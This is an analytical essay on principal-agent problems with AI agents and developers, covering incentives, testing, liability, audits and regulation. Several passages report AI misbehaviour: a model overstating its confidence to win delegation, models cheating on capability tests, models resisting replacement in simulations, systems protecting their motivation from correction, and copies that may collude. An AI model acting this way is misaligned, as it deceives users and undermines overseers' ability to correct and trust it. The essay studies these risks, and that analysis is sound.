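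For instance, suppose a finished task is worth 10 to the principal, doing it herself costs her 6, and the agent charges a fee of 2 even if it fails. She makes 4 by doing the task herself, so she should delegate only if the agent's chance of success is above 60%. An agent that wants fees would like her to delegate every time.

Fear for its reputation can't keep the agent completely honest. If the user trusted every report, she would put a failure down to bad luck. Bluffing would then do the agent's reputation no harm, so it would bluff. Greater trust can therefore lead to more bluffing. An agent whose reputation could survive a failure bluffs on every hard task, while one that would lose the user's trust after one failure bluffs only some of the time, provided it cares enough about later fees.

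A strategic agent may occasionally understate its confidence too. The user sees how the agent performs only if she delegates, so the agent can avoid a visible failure by reporting low confidence. Understating benefits the agent only if she believes that fewer than half of all agents are honest.

Arghal and colleagues put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success, so that it could not misjudge its own ability. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail, and low confidence on fewer than 2% of the tasks it would probably complete. Where the theory predicts that an agent will always bluff, the model bluffed 72% of the time. It seems to have underestimated how readily the user would delegate. It put the chance at 68% after a report of high confidence, when she was certain to delegate.

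The model also had to estimate its chances of correctly answering real multiple-choice questions in mathematics. When the researchers simply asked, outside the game, its confidence averaged 82% and its accuracy was 73%. The game's incentives doubled this gap. Among answers given with at least 90% confidence, 87% were right outside the game and 74% during it.

Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who believed these false reports would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Even if she knew exactly how often the agent bluffed, 71% of this loss would remain, because she still couldn't tell which of its confident reports were false.

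The experiment doesn't show that AI systems on the market chase fees. The user was a mathematical rule, the game made fees the agent's objective, and Arghal and colleagues tested only one model. Zhou and Ackerman, by contrast, found that models didn't write better when a supposed competition offered an outcome they ranked highly. A model may follow an assigned objective without pursuing one of its own. But many companies earn more when people use their systems more, and training that rewards heavier use could have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

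### Permissions that change over time

A company can also use an agent's future permissions to encourage good behaviour now. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the model of Bergemann and colleagues to agents whose types and permissions change over time. Tian separates what an agent can do from what its principal authorises it to do. For example, a system may be able to move money from the first day but get permission only after a few months of good work.

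In Tian's model, a principal extends an agent's authority in stages for an unusual reason. The agent has private information about how much it values control, and to get honest reports, the principal gives it less control at first than she would if she had that information. As the agent changes, what it knew at the start becomes less relevant, and this extra restriction fades even if the agent's behaviour hasn't earned it more trust. If initial differences between agents halve each month, so does the restriction.

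Another part of the restriction may remain because the agent still decides how to use its authority, and the principal may not be able to reward good use strongly enough. Permissions therefore don't have to widen steadily, and the principal would still need to make the agent obey even if she knew its type perfectly. Tian's example also assumes that the principal can reward and charge the agent as she could a person, which is doubtful for an AI system.

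Tian finds that better monitoring never hurts a principal who can discard information she doesn't need, but that she may do better to withhold some results from the agent. Suppose a company will widen an agent's permissions after ten tasks without misconduct. If the company tells the agent after the third task that it has already failed, the agent has nothing to lose by misbehaving in the remaining seven. The company might do better to announce the result at the end, although waiting would be risky if the third task revealed something dangerous.

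### Scores that depend on cheating

The theory of sandbagging assumes that an agent cannot appear more capable than it is. This assumption holds for tests that an agent can pass only by having the ability being tested, but it holds less well for tests on which the agent can cheat.

METR's June 2026 estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much cheating can affect the results of a capability test. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the results robust.

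More data would narrow the statistical error in each estimate, but it wouldn't show which estimate to use. Counting a cheated run as a failure treats the model as unable to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success treats cheating as the skill the task was meant to measure. Leaving the run out assumes the model would have done about as well on that task as on the others. Each choice depends on a guess about what the model would have done if it had cooperated, so METR can't measure the model's capability separately from its cooperativeness.

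Cheating could also make testing harmful in the favourable case, where more capable agents are less biased. In that version of the purchasing example, the less capable agent had a bias of 0.3 and couldn't pass the test for the looser limit. If it can pass by cheating, the company's average loss rises from 31.3 to 36.0, which is more than the company would lose by giving every agent the common limit of 0.78. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently looking for a way to fool a scorer, so developers have to take this possibility seriously.

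Which estimate a company should use also depends on what it is deciding. To judge how much useful work it can delegate to Sol, it should start from the low estimate, because a faked result is useless to it. But the low estimate may be badly misleading about what harm Sol could do, because an agent that can find a way around a test may also find a way around the company's restrictions.

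## Do pay, punishment and competition work on AI systems?

Employers can't test their staff perfectly either, but they can still delegate because even a worker of doubtful character has reasons to do the job. She wants her wages, and she knows that her employer could dismiss her, sue her, warn others about her or hire somebody cheaper. Hanson expects owners to use similar incentives to manage AI systems, as they do with human managers. But each of these pressures works only if certain things are true of the agent.

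| Tool | Why it works on a person | What would have to be true of an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | She works to get the money | It wants what the principal offers |
| Dismissal | She would lose a job worth keeping | It values its future tasks and can't prevent its removal |
| Lawsuits | She could lose money or her freedom | It has something a court can take |
| Reputation | Future employers would hear about her | It keeps one identity and cares about later work |
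| Rivals | Somebody else would do the job for less | Its rivals differ from it and don't side with it |

### Wages

Kolt doubts that pay will work, because AI agents don't value money by default. A developer could build one that cared about its own resources, but this would create the conflict of interest that pay is supposed to prevent. For example, a purchasing agent that wanted commission would have a reason to buy more than the company needs. Kolt adds that many failures come from incompetence, which better pay can't fix. This last objection gets weaker as AI systems improve. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were clearly competent.

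A principal could reward an AI system with something other than money, most obviously computing power, which the system could use for almost any aim. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* proposes that a personal AI assistant should earn or lose thinking time, memory and permissions according to its record. At present, users buy these things or set them once, regardless of how the assistant behaves. Such a reward counts as an incentive only if the principal controls it, the agent knows about it when deciding what to do, it depends on verified results, and the agent can use it. Flattery or pressure in a prompt fails the first two conditions.

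The paper reports 240 runs with two language models on 60 tasks whose results the experimenter could check. Prompts that mentioned incentives had no detectable effect on success. Giving the models more computing power raised their success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost.

More computing power can improve an agent's work whether or not the agent wants it, so this result doesn't show that computing power works as an incentive. To test for motivation, an experimenter would have to promise more computing power for later tasks and see whether the agent did better on the present one. The paper also reports a simulation in which its scheme cut cheating from 33.3% of cases to 11.5%, but the simulated agent responds to incentives because its designer built it to.

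As a tool, the extra computing power is worth buying only for valuable tasks. It adds 0.4 successes per task and costs 3.8 times as much as a cheap run, so each additional success costs as much as 9.5 cheap runs. A principal who only wants the most successes for her money should buy it only where cheap runs succeed less than 1/4.8, or 21%, of the time.

Language models can follow incentives closely when the incentives are part of the task. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested this with a game for two agents. An agent can do its own job and collect 0.35 points. Or it can give up those points and pay a fee to find a hidden danger in its partner's job, which wins the team 1 point. It keeps only a share of that point, so checking benefits it only if

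share > 0.35 + fee.

Malenfant varied the agent's share and the fee across 3,015 decisions per model, with a scripted partner that always did its part. With a fee of 0.10, an agent that cares only about its own points should run the check when its share is above 45%. The team would gain at any share, because the check brings in 1 point and costs 0.45.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol always checked when its share was just above the threshold and never when it was just below. Nemotron-3 Ultra, another language model, did almost the same, checking in 404 of 405 decisions just above the threshold and in none of 405 just below it. Two Anthropic models often checked even when doing so would lose them points, Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3% of these decisions and Fable 5 in 97.9%. Both understood the payoffs perfectly, and their written reasoning sometimes mentioned protecting the partner.

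The points were worth nothing outside the game, so Sol's precision shows that it can work out what an incentive requires and act on it, but not that it wants anything. Fable's generosity suggests that a good disposition might partly replace a wage. However, Fable was much less generous in a fuller version of the game, where both agents also had to warn each other and use the warnings. It checked 55.6% of the time when checking was free and never when the fee was 0.40, so a principal who saw only the first experiment would have trusted it too much.

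Paying for results can reward reliance on a shortcut, a familiar problem that also appears in Malenfant's game. He used an automatic method to rewrite the instructions of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to raise the team's score. The team's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the team almost stopped checking. In the training games, the most attractive option was always the dangerous one, and the new instructions exploited this pattern. When Malenfant broke the pattern, success fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, the team always failed. A principal who paid only for success would have thought the team was doing excellent work until conditions changed.

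Wages work more simply when they go to the company that runs the AI system. Suppose a correct answer is worth 100 to a customer. The company can use a cheap model, which costs it 2 and is right 40% of the time, or a better one, which costs 10 and is right 80% of the time. If the customer pays a flat fee, the company does best to use the cheap model. If she pays a share *s* of the value of each correct answer, the company will use the better model when

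80*s* − 10 ≥ 40*s* − 2, and so *s* ≥ 0.2.

At that share, the customer keeps 64 on average and the company makes a profit of 6. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) studies such contracts. In one experiment, the agent chose between two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.2 model to solve mathematics problems. A program playing the principal tried 21 possible shares over 3,000 rounds and settled close to the share that is best in theory. The researchers had already trained the agent to do what paid it best, so the experiment doesn't test whether language models respond to pay without such training. But a company that sells AI services does want money, so a customer who can check the answers can use pay to influence the company.

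### When the agent is wrong about its pay

The agent's beliefs affect how much a principal has to offer. In the original bonus example, effort costs the agent 10 and raises the chance of success from 40% to 80%. The table shows what happens if the agent is wrong about the 80%.

| Chance of success the agent expects from effort | Bonus needed | Principal expects | Agent thinks it will gain | Agent gains on average |
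|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| 80% | 25 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 20 | 64 | 8 | 6 |

An agent that underrates what its effort achieves costs so much to motivate that the principal does no better than with an idle agent, while an overconfident agent is cheap. *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) simulated longer tasks in which the agent misjudged where its actions would lead. Over 20 randomly generated problems, the principal promised this agent more than it would have promised a well-informed one, but paid less and ended up better off, presumably by attaching large rewards to outcomes that the agent wrongly thought likely.

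Yılmaz and colleagues used no language models. They assume that the principal knows exactly how the world works and the agent is mistaken, but with a capable AI system, the principal may be the mistaken one. Their result also gives an AI system a reason to be suspicious of generous offers, since the principal profits when the agent believes too much.

### Deals in return for cooperation

Some AI safety researchers still propose that developers promise an AI system something it values, such as computing time or resources to spend later, if it admits to aims its developer doesn't share or works honestly despite them. The system would have to choose between accepting the deal and betraying the developer to try to get what it wants.

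Suppose a successful betrayal is worth 100 to the system, a failed one is worth nothing, and the deal is worth *D* if the developer keeps its promise. If the system thinks betrayal would succeed with probability *r* and the developer would keep its promise with probability *k*, it should accept when

*kD* > 100*r*.

| Chance that betrayal succeeds | Chance that the developer keeps its promise | Deal must be worth more than |
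|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 20 |
| 10% | 90% | 11 |
| 60% | 90% | 67 |
| 60% | 50% | 120 |

Developers can therefore offer the least to systems that are unlikely to get away with betrayal. In the last row, the developer would have to offer more than the system could win by betraying it. If the developer becomes more trustworthy, the offer it needs to make falls by nearly half in the first two rows, but trust is hard to build when the system can't sue anyone for breaking a promise. Developers also test models with invented offers, so a model that has learned this may treat a real offer as another test.

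A developer that pays for confessions also gives a well-behaved system a reason to falsely confess to a secret aim. The developer would have to check each confession, perhaps by looking for misconduct that only a system with that aim would have hidden. It also isn't clear that present systems want anything enough to bargain for it. Zhou and Ackerman found that models didn't write better when good work would supposedly bring about an outcome they preferred. This is only weak evidence against deals, because a system that doesn't try harder for a reward might still prefer a safe offer to a risky betrayal.

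### Dismissal

The threat of dismissal works only if the agent has something to lose. Suppose an agent values idling at 10, and its principal catches and dismisses half of all idlers. The agent will work only if it values keeping the job at 20 or more. A well-paid employee may easily value a job that much. An AI system will do so only if it cares about later tasks, and if the system that carries them out will still be the same agent in a sense it cares about.

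*Incentive-Responsive Agents* concludes that a principal should let a good agent keep its memory and record, so that it has a future relationship with her to lose. But this conflicts with the tests that Chen and colleagues designed, which work because the principal erases the agent's memory after each task. A company could try to get both benefits by first testing copies whose memories it erases, then letting one copy build up a history. The copies being tested might recognise a test by their lack of a history, so the company would have to give them a convincing fake one.

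An agent that values its job may also defend it, as some models did when threatened with replacement in simulations Rauba and colleagues cite. Suppose the agent, once caught, could avoid dismissal by spending 5 to delete the evidence. At a 50% chance of detection, the threat would then cost it only 2.5 on average, too little to stop it from idling. Kolt warns that a system built to value its freedom, so that people could punish it, would have a reason to resist being shut down. He adds that a company may depend on an agent too heavily to shut it down.

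Dismissal can protect the principal even if it deters nobody. An employer who fires an embezzler stops losing money, whether or not the embezzler minds being fired. Alice's trial of Bob relied only on this protection. AI systems are easier to dismiss than people in one respect: a developer that still controls its computers can stop every copy at once, without notice or severance pay. But a customer who replaces a misbehaving copy with another copy of the same model mostly just erases its memory.

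### Lawsuits and enforceable terms

To deter theft, a lawsuit has to take something from the person who loses it. Suppose an agent can earn 10 from honest work or steal 100, and the principal catches half of all thieves and recovers the money. Stealing is then worth 50 on average. To make honesty the better choice, a court would have to impose a further penalty of more than 80, since at 80 stealing is still worth as much as honest work (0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 = 10). If the agent has nothing else to lose, the principal would have to catch more than 90% of thieves instead.

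An AI system that owns nothing is in this second position. Kolt discusses the philosopher Matthew Oliver's suggestion that the law could make AI programs legal persons and give them assets from which to pay damages. The programs could then lose those assets, which would work like the deposit that removed the agent's rent in the original bonus example. But a deposit deters a system only if the system cares about keeping it, and Oliver points out that a system built to care about its own resources would have conflicts of interest with the people it works for.

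Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, thinks Hanson's whole case depends on enforcement. As Carlier and Davidson summarise the objection, most agency models assume enforceable contracts, but institutions may be unable to enforce them against advanced AI. Armstrong argues that Hanson took his reassurance from business, where courts and regulators punish the worst behaviour. In politics, where nobody may be strong enough to punish a regent or a general, agents have imprisoned and killed the rulers they served. He concludes that agents betray their principals when they can get away with it, and that people can't count on institutions to stop powerful AI systems from doing the same.

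Armstrong exaggerates, because many people could rob an employer or an elderly relative without getting caught and don't. Malenfant's results suggest that AI systems, too, may sometimes behave decently without any threat. But Armstrong identifies a real gap in the evidence, because studies of ordinary business measure how agents behave when the police and courts could punish them, which doesn't show how the same agents would behave otherwise.

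Carlier and Davidson agree that contracts might be unenforceable if AI systems became powerful very quickly. Otherwise, they expect people to be able to enforce contracts while AI systems are about as intelligent as people, or later if they use powerful AI systems to do so. They add that people would soon notice if they couldn't hold AI systems to their contracts and would stop using those systems, so people could enforce contracts with any AI system in wide use.

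One commenter on their post called this plausible but debatable, and objected that it assumes part of what is in dispute. Those who fear AI catastrophe often expect that people won't notice the problem in time, or won't be able to stop by then. The commenter still accepted that trial and error gives some reason to expect enforceable terms. That seems right for failures that are frequent and easy to see, since a company will stop using an agent that steals from it every week.

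An agent may behave well for years because it can't yet get away with misbehaving, and a company may keep using it. The company would learn only that it could enforce its terms against the agent it had at the start. A company may also keep using a harmful system because outsiders bear most of the losses and stopping alone would put it behind its rivals.

Another commenter thought the argument about courts was irrelevant because people usually write computer programs rather than hire them under legal contracts. A developer similarly tries to shape what an AI system is motivated to do. On this view, the "contract" is the system's motivation, and no court needs to enforce it because the system acts on it anyway. A sufficiently capable system might even protect its motivation from change, since a change would make it less likely to achieve its current aims.

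The commenter admitted two difficulties. A system might agree to change its own aims as part of a bargain with someone else. The system's program might also be too complicated for people to understand, so they wouldn't know what they had written into the "contract". Carlier and Davidson replied that both kinds of contract are relevant. Economists would treat the system's motivation as the agent's preferences and would still have to assume somebody can enforce the terms of a job.

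The commenter is right that most delegation to AI doesn't rely on courts, but Armstrong's worry remains. Courts let people manage agents whose motives they dislike. Without them, a developer that gets a system's motivation wrong would need another way to make it behave, and having the system pursue the mistaken objective more precisely wouldn't provide one. A system that faithfully protected its motivation would also be harder to correct.

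### Reputation

Reputation works on an agent that cares who will find out what it did. An early experiment in *Of Models and Tin Men* (Phelps and Ranson, 2023) came close to testing this by asking OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as shopping assistants. Each assistant had to serve its customer's interests, but its instructions also said that it represented the oil company Shell, believed in fossil fuels and wanted to maximise Shell's profits. The customer cared about the environment and preferred an electric car. The assistant could buy a Tesla for $40,000 or a Porsche Cayenne for $50,000, and had to explain its choice.

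Phelps and Ranson varied who would supposedly read the explanation: the customer, Shell, both or neither. They ran each condition 30 times at each of two randomness settings, for a total of 480 runs across the two models. In a further 480 runs, which served as a control, the assistant followed OpenAI's ethical guidelines, and the customer wanted a Nazi propaganda film but would settle for a romantic comedy. Both models chose the comedy in every answer that recorded a choice.

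In the car experiment, GPT-4 bought the Porsche in all but 7 of its 240 runs. GPT-3.5's choice depended on whether Shell would see its explanation. When Shell wouldn't see it, GPT-3.5 bought the Tesla in 90 of the 92 runs that recorded a choice, but when Shell would, it bought the Porsche in 80 of 117. The Tesla figure may be a little misleading, because 28 of the 120 runs in those conditions recorded no choice, compared with 3 of 120 when Shell would see the explanation.

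Phelps and Ranson concluded that transparency might help to align such models with their users. Their result also shows that transparency helps whoever is watching, since GPT-3.5 served the customer best when Shell wasn't watching. The conflict of interest came from the instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that the models had aims of their own. Phelps and Ranson suggested that bonuses might work on language models as they do on salespeople, but didn't offer any. Both models are long out of date, and the more capable one was less sensitive to its audience.

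An AI system's reputation covers every copy of the system. If one copy steals, a customer has good reason to worry about all the others, whereas an accountant who steals may have honest colleagues. This makes an AI system's reputation more informative than a person's, at least until the developer changes the model without changing its name.

Sharing a reputation across copies of a model may not make reputational penalties a better deterrent. Suppose 1,000 copies each do a job worth 20 to the copy that does it, and customers will abandon the model if any copy steals. A copy that steals risks 20,000 if it cares about all the copies, but only 20 if it cares just about itself. The developer risks the whole business in either case. Kolt mentions the argument that developers are sensitive to their reputations and might train their agents to take this into account. A developer could do this even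 if the agent didn't care what anyone thought of it.

### Competition among copies

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson listed unique agents and agents that coordinate easily among the things that make agency problems worse. An AI system that anyone can copy isn't unique, but its copies may coordinate very easily.

Copying would remove the rent of 6 in the earlier hidden-type example, because the principal could fill every position with copies of the low-cost agent. The rent of 10 in the hidden-effort example would remain, because every copy would need the same bonus to stop it from idling.

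A principal can also have rival agents check one another's work. Suppose each agent cheats on 10% of tasks, and cheating goes undetected only if every checker also cheats. If the agents cheat independently, cheating goes undetected on 1% of tasks with one checker and 0.1% with two. The middle column of the table instead assumes that in half of all cases a common cause, such as a flaw in training, makes either every agent cheat or none of them.

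| Number of checkers | Cheats that get through if agents cheat independently | If they share a cause half the time | If they always cheat together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 5.05% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 5.005% | 10% |

Adding more copies hardly helps if they share the same flaw. The principal would do better with one checker that has different flaws, probably from another developer. She should still measure how often the two systems fail on the same tasks, because developers often use similar data and methods. If each system cheats on 10% of test tasks, their cheating looks independent when both cheat on the same 1% of tasks, but the second system adds very little protection when both cheat on the same 8%.

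Agents can also help one another deliberately, as those that attacked Hugging Face did. Fable's willingness to sacrifice points for its partner is welcome in a teammate, but a principal might not want the same generosity between an agent and the agent that audits it. Malenfant didn't test whether Fable would also cover up a partner's misconduct, which is very different from protecting a partner from danger.

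Kolt raises another case, in which a buyer's AI agent negotiates a price with a seller's agent and the same company built and runs both. The two agents are supposed to be opponents, but they may have the same habits and weaknesses, and the company's own interests may favour one side. A law firm with clients on both sides of a sale has a similar conflict, and the usual remedy is to use another firm. This remedy is less useful if a few developers supply nearly all the agents.

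### Kolt's alternative

Kolt thinks monitoring, like incentives and enforcement, may fail. AI agents can work too fast, and in too many places, for people to follow. Some of their work, such as deciding how to run a shop, is hard to judge even afterwards. People who buy a system because it does a job better than they can will also find it hard to tell whether it has done the job well. Other AI systems could do the monitoring, but they could fail in the same ways, and people might trust the arrangement too much. Even successful monitoring only detects misconduct, so someone still has to act on it.

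He proposes to build governance around inclusivity, visibility and liability. Inclusivity means that an AI agent shouldn't be loyal only to its user. For example, an agent that runs an online business shouldn't raise profits through unfair price discrimination or buy goods that do great environmental harm. This principle addresses harm to outsiders, which the usual tools neglect because the principal has no reason to prevent it. But it doesn't make the agent more likely to do as it should, and it gives the agent more people's interests to balance.

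Visibility would include identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved in a transaction, systems that track agents as they work, and logs of what they did. Kolt would also give outside auditors more access to the underlying models, including their code and training data. In some ways AI agents are easier to study than people. They can record all their actions automatically, and developers can read their written reasoning, though that reasoning may not reflect how they reached a decision. Researchers can also run experiments on them that nobody could run on employees, such as deliberately building a deceptive agent to test whether safeguards catch it.

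Much of this is monitoring, so it has the weaknesses Kolt himself describes. A complete log of a million transactions is useless if nobody can tell which were wrong. Identifiers are more promising because the other tools depend on them. A customer can't avoid a badly behaved system, or make sure its replacement isn't another copy of it, unless she knows which system she dealt with.

Kolt's third principle, liability, would apply to the people and companies that build, supply and use AI agents. He would assign it partly according to who could have prevented the harm and who can pay for it. Ordinary agency law could instead reward companies for supervising their AI systems less, because it tends to hold a principal less responsible for an agent she doesn't control. Kolt's approach doesn't depend on whether an AI system minds losing money, because developers and deployers do.

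## Can regulation make developers act for the public?

Kolt proposes holding developers liable, which treats them as agents whose principal is the public. The public sees little of how carefully a developer works, and it can't just hire a different one, because a rival's mistakes could do as much harm.

### Paying a developer to be careful

Yoo and Giannetti, in *Ethical AI Systems and Shared Accountability* (2024), model a simpler relationship in which a user pays a developer to align a system. High effort costs the developer more than low effort and makes good results more likely, but either level can produce any result, so the user can't tell from the result how hard the developer tried. Yoo and Giannetti prove that if the developer is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average gain, the user can still do as well as if she had watched it work.

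The contract that achieves this gives the developer the whole benefit of the system, minus a fixed price. The developer then bears the full effect of its effort on that benefit, so it chooses the effort the user would have chosen. In the original bonus example, where success is worth 100 and effort costing 10 raises its chance from 40% to 80%, the price is 70. The developer keeps 30 if the system succeeds and owes 70 if it fails. With effort, the developer averages 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10, which just covers the effort. Without effort, it would lose 30 on average.

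In effect, the user sells the system's benefits to the developer, the reverse of a chatbot subscription. The contract also covers only benefits to the user. Yoo and Giannetti conclude that users who want more ethical systems must pay developers more, but users have little reason to pay for care that protects strangers. They acknowledge that their model assumes rational developers and leaves out social pressure and rapid technical change. A more serious problem for regulation is that the developer must always be able to pay what it owes.

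### Losses larger than the firm

Suppose a precaution costs $2 billion and cuts the chance of a $1,000 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The average loss falls from $10 billion to $5 billion, so society gains $3 billion after paying for the precaution. But a firm worth $100 billion can lose no more than that, however much a court awards against it. The precaution cuts the firm's own average loss by only 0.5% of $100 billion, or $0.5 billion, so the firm declines to spend $2 billion on it.

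The precaution is worthwhile for a firm worth more than $400 billion, and some developers are now worth far more. Anthropic's market value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, and then fell to about $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The table assumes that a firm pays for all the harm it causes until it has nothing left.

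| Firm's worth ($bn) | Size of disaster ($bn) | Precaution saves society ($bn) | Precaution saves the firm ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 1,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 1,300 | 1,000 | 5 | 5 |
| 1,300 | 10,000 | 50 | 6.5 |

Limited liability therefore distorts the choices of small developers most, and affects large ones only when the possible disaster is even larger. In the last row, the firm would refuse to spend $7 billion on a precaution that would save society as a whole $50 billion.

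High market values are less reassuring than they appear in the table. They consist mostly of expected profits, many of which would disappear after a disaster. The prospect of that loss would still give shareholders a reason to be careful, but victims could not collect the lost value as compensation. Victims also have to prove which system harmed them. If they could do so only a third of the time, and the firm otherwise carried on as before, the precaution in the third row would save the firm about $1.7 billion, and the firm would decline that precaution too.

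A government could require developers to insure against the full loss. If the insurer could check whether a firm had taken the precaution, it would lower the premium from $10 billion to $5 billion for a firm that had, and the firm would spend the $2 billion to take it. An insurer that couldn't check would have to charge careful and careless firms the same. A fully insured firm would then save nothing by being careful, not even the $0.5 billion it saved without insurance.

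No insurer could pay $1,000 billion. If cover were limited to $20 billion, the precaution would lower a fair premium by only $0.1 billion. Insurers also set prices from past claims, and they have none for a disaster of this kind. Insurance is better suited to losses that happen often enough to be priced this way, such as an agent's mistaken payments.

### Fines and licences

A rule that requires the precaution doesn't depend on the firm having money left after a disaster, but the penalty has to be large enough to deter the firm from breaking the rule. The $100 billion firm saves $1.5 billion by skipping the precaution, so if inspectors catch half of all offenders, the fine has to exceed $3 billion. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. That may be enough to make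 a firm file a report, but not to make it spend $2 billion on a precaution.

The European Union's AI Act has stronger sanctions for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the firm in the example had a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $0.6 billion, still less than it saves by skipping the precaution. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. Losing the European market could cost a developer far more than the fine. But the Commission has much less power over what a developer in California does with a model before selling it, and the attack on Hugging Face began in OpenAI's own tests.

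Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants American law to cover this earlier stage. Under the proposals described in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), developers would assess risks before they trained a new model or used it internally. Government agencies or licensed private organisations would test models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that were too dangerous. A ban protects the public even if the firm could never pay damages. But the power to ban also creates an agency problem in the regulator itself, because very different people criticise officials for wrongly approving a model than for wrongly blocking one.

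The public may not know what its officials have agreed to. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models, the most capable ones, before release, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) recounts. In August, the White House went over the testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but declined to publish it, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Keeping the details of a test secret can stop developers from preparing for it, but it also prevents voters from judging whether the test is any good.

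The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would rely on private verifiers. Frontier developers would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill would also move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (SB 315) to the federal level. A single federal rule would stop developers from choosing the most lenient state, but if Congress passed a weak rule, states could not make up for it.

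According to Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this approach, the bill would license competing verifiers and let the government revoke the licence of any whose work failed in practice. Competition could improve their methods, but it could also reward the most lenient verifiers if developers choose their own. Revocation deters leniency only if bad work is discovered, and a verifier that overlooks a one-in-a-hundred risk of disaster will probably keep its licence for years. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more power to make companies fix weaknesses early, not just when a catastrophe is imminent.

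OpenAI has endorsed a bill that would make outside reviews of AI models compulsory, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of any federal effort was still unclear and that the states might move faster.

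### Auditors who depend on their clients

An auditor is meant to work for the public, but the firm it examines often pays its fee. Suppose an auditor makes $1 million a year from a client and expects to keep the work for five years unless it reports a serious fault. Reporting one would then cost it $5 million in fees. If it keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that the fault comes out and it loses $20 million in other business. That is an average loss of $2 million, so the auditor does better financially by keeping quiet. If a public body chose auditors by lot and paid them from a common fund, auditors would no longer lose clients by reporting faults.

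The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a reform of this kind on industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Before the reform, plants hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The reform assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the plants cut their pollution. The results, published in 2013, are strong evidence that it matters who pays the auditors. But nobody can check an auditor's opinion of what a model would do in an unusual situation as simply as a second technician can measure the same chimney.

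AI audits look more like the old system in Gujarat. Anthropic will pay the consulting company Accenture to evaluate it, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators working inside a developer should have no other significant business with it. Anthropic also plans trials with non-profits that would use their own funding. These non-profits would receive no fee from Anthropic, but they would still depend on its permission for access.

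An auditor that depends on a developer for work may still criticize it. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI that speeds up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too crude to provide much evidence about the risk. METR did not lose the client over this criticism, and Anthropic has since given it much more access. However, METR has a reputation for independence to protect, and a commercial auditor with a larger payroll might be hurt more by losing a client.

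### Evaluators inside the firm

An auditor who reads only what a firm sends can miss what the firm leaves out. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing the redacted material. Evaluators with the lowest of three levels of access still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

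Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, though it concedes that the parallel is imperfect. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. Big banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and procedures refined over decades, while six people at an AI developer would struggle to read everything. The more important difference is that a bank's examiners represent an authority that can order the bank to change, while METR can only publish, and Anthropic could end the arrangement.

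OpenAI followed on 16 November, making agreements with four groups that study AI systems: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developer. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of that promise.

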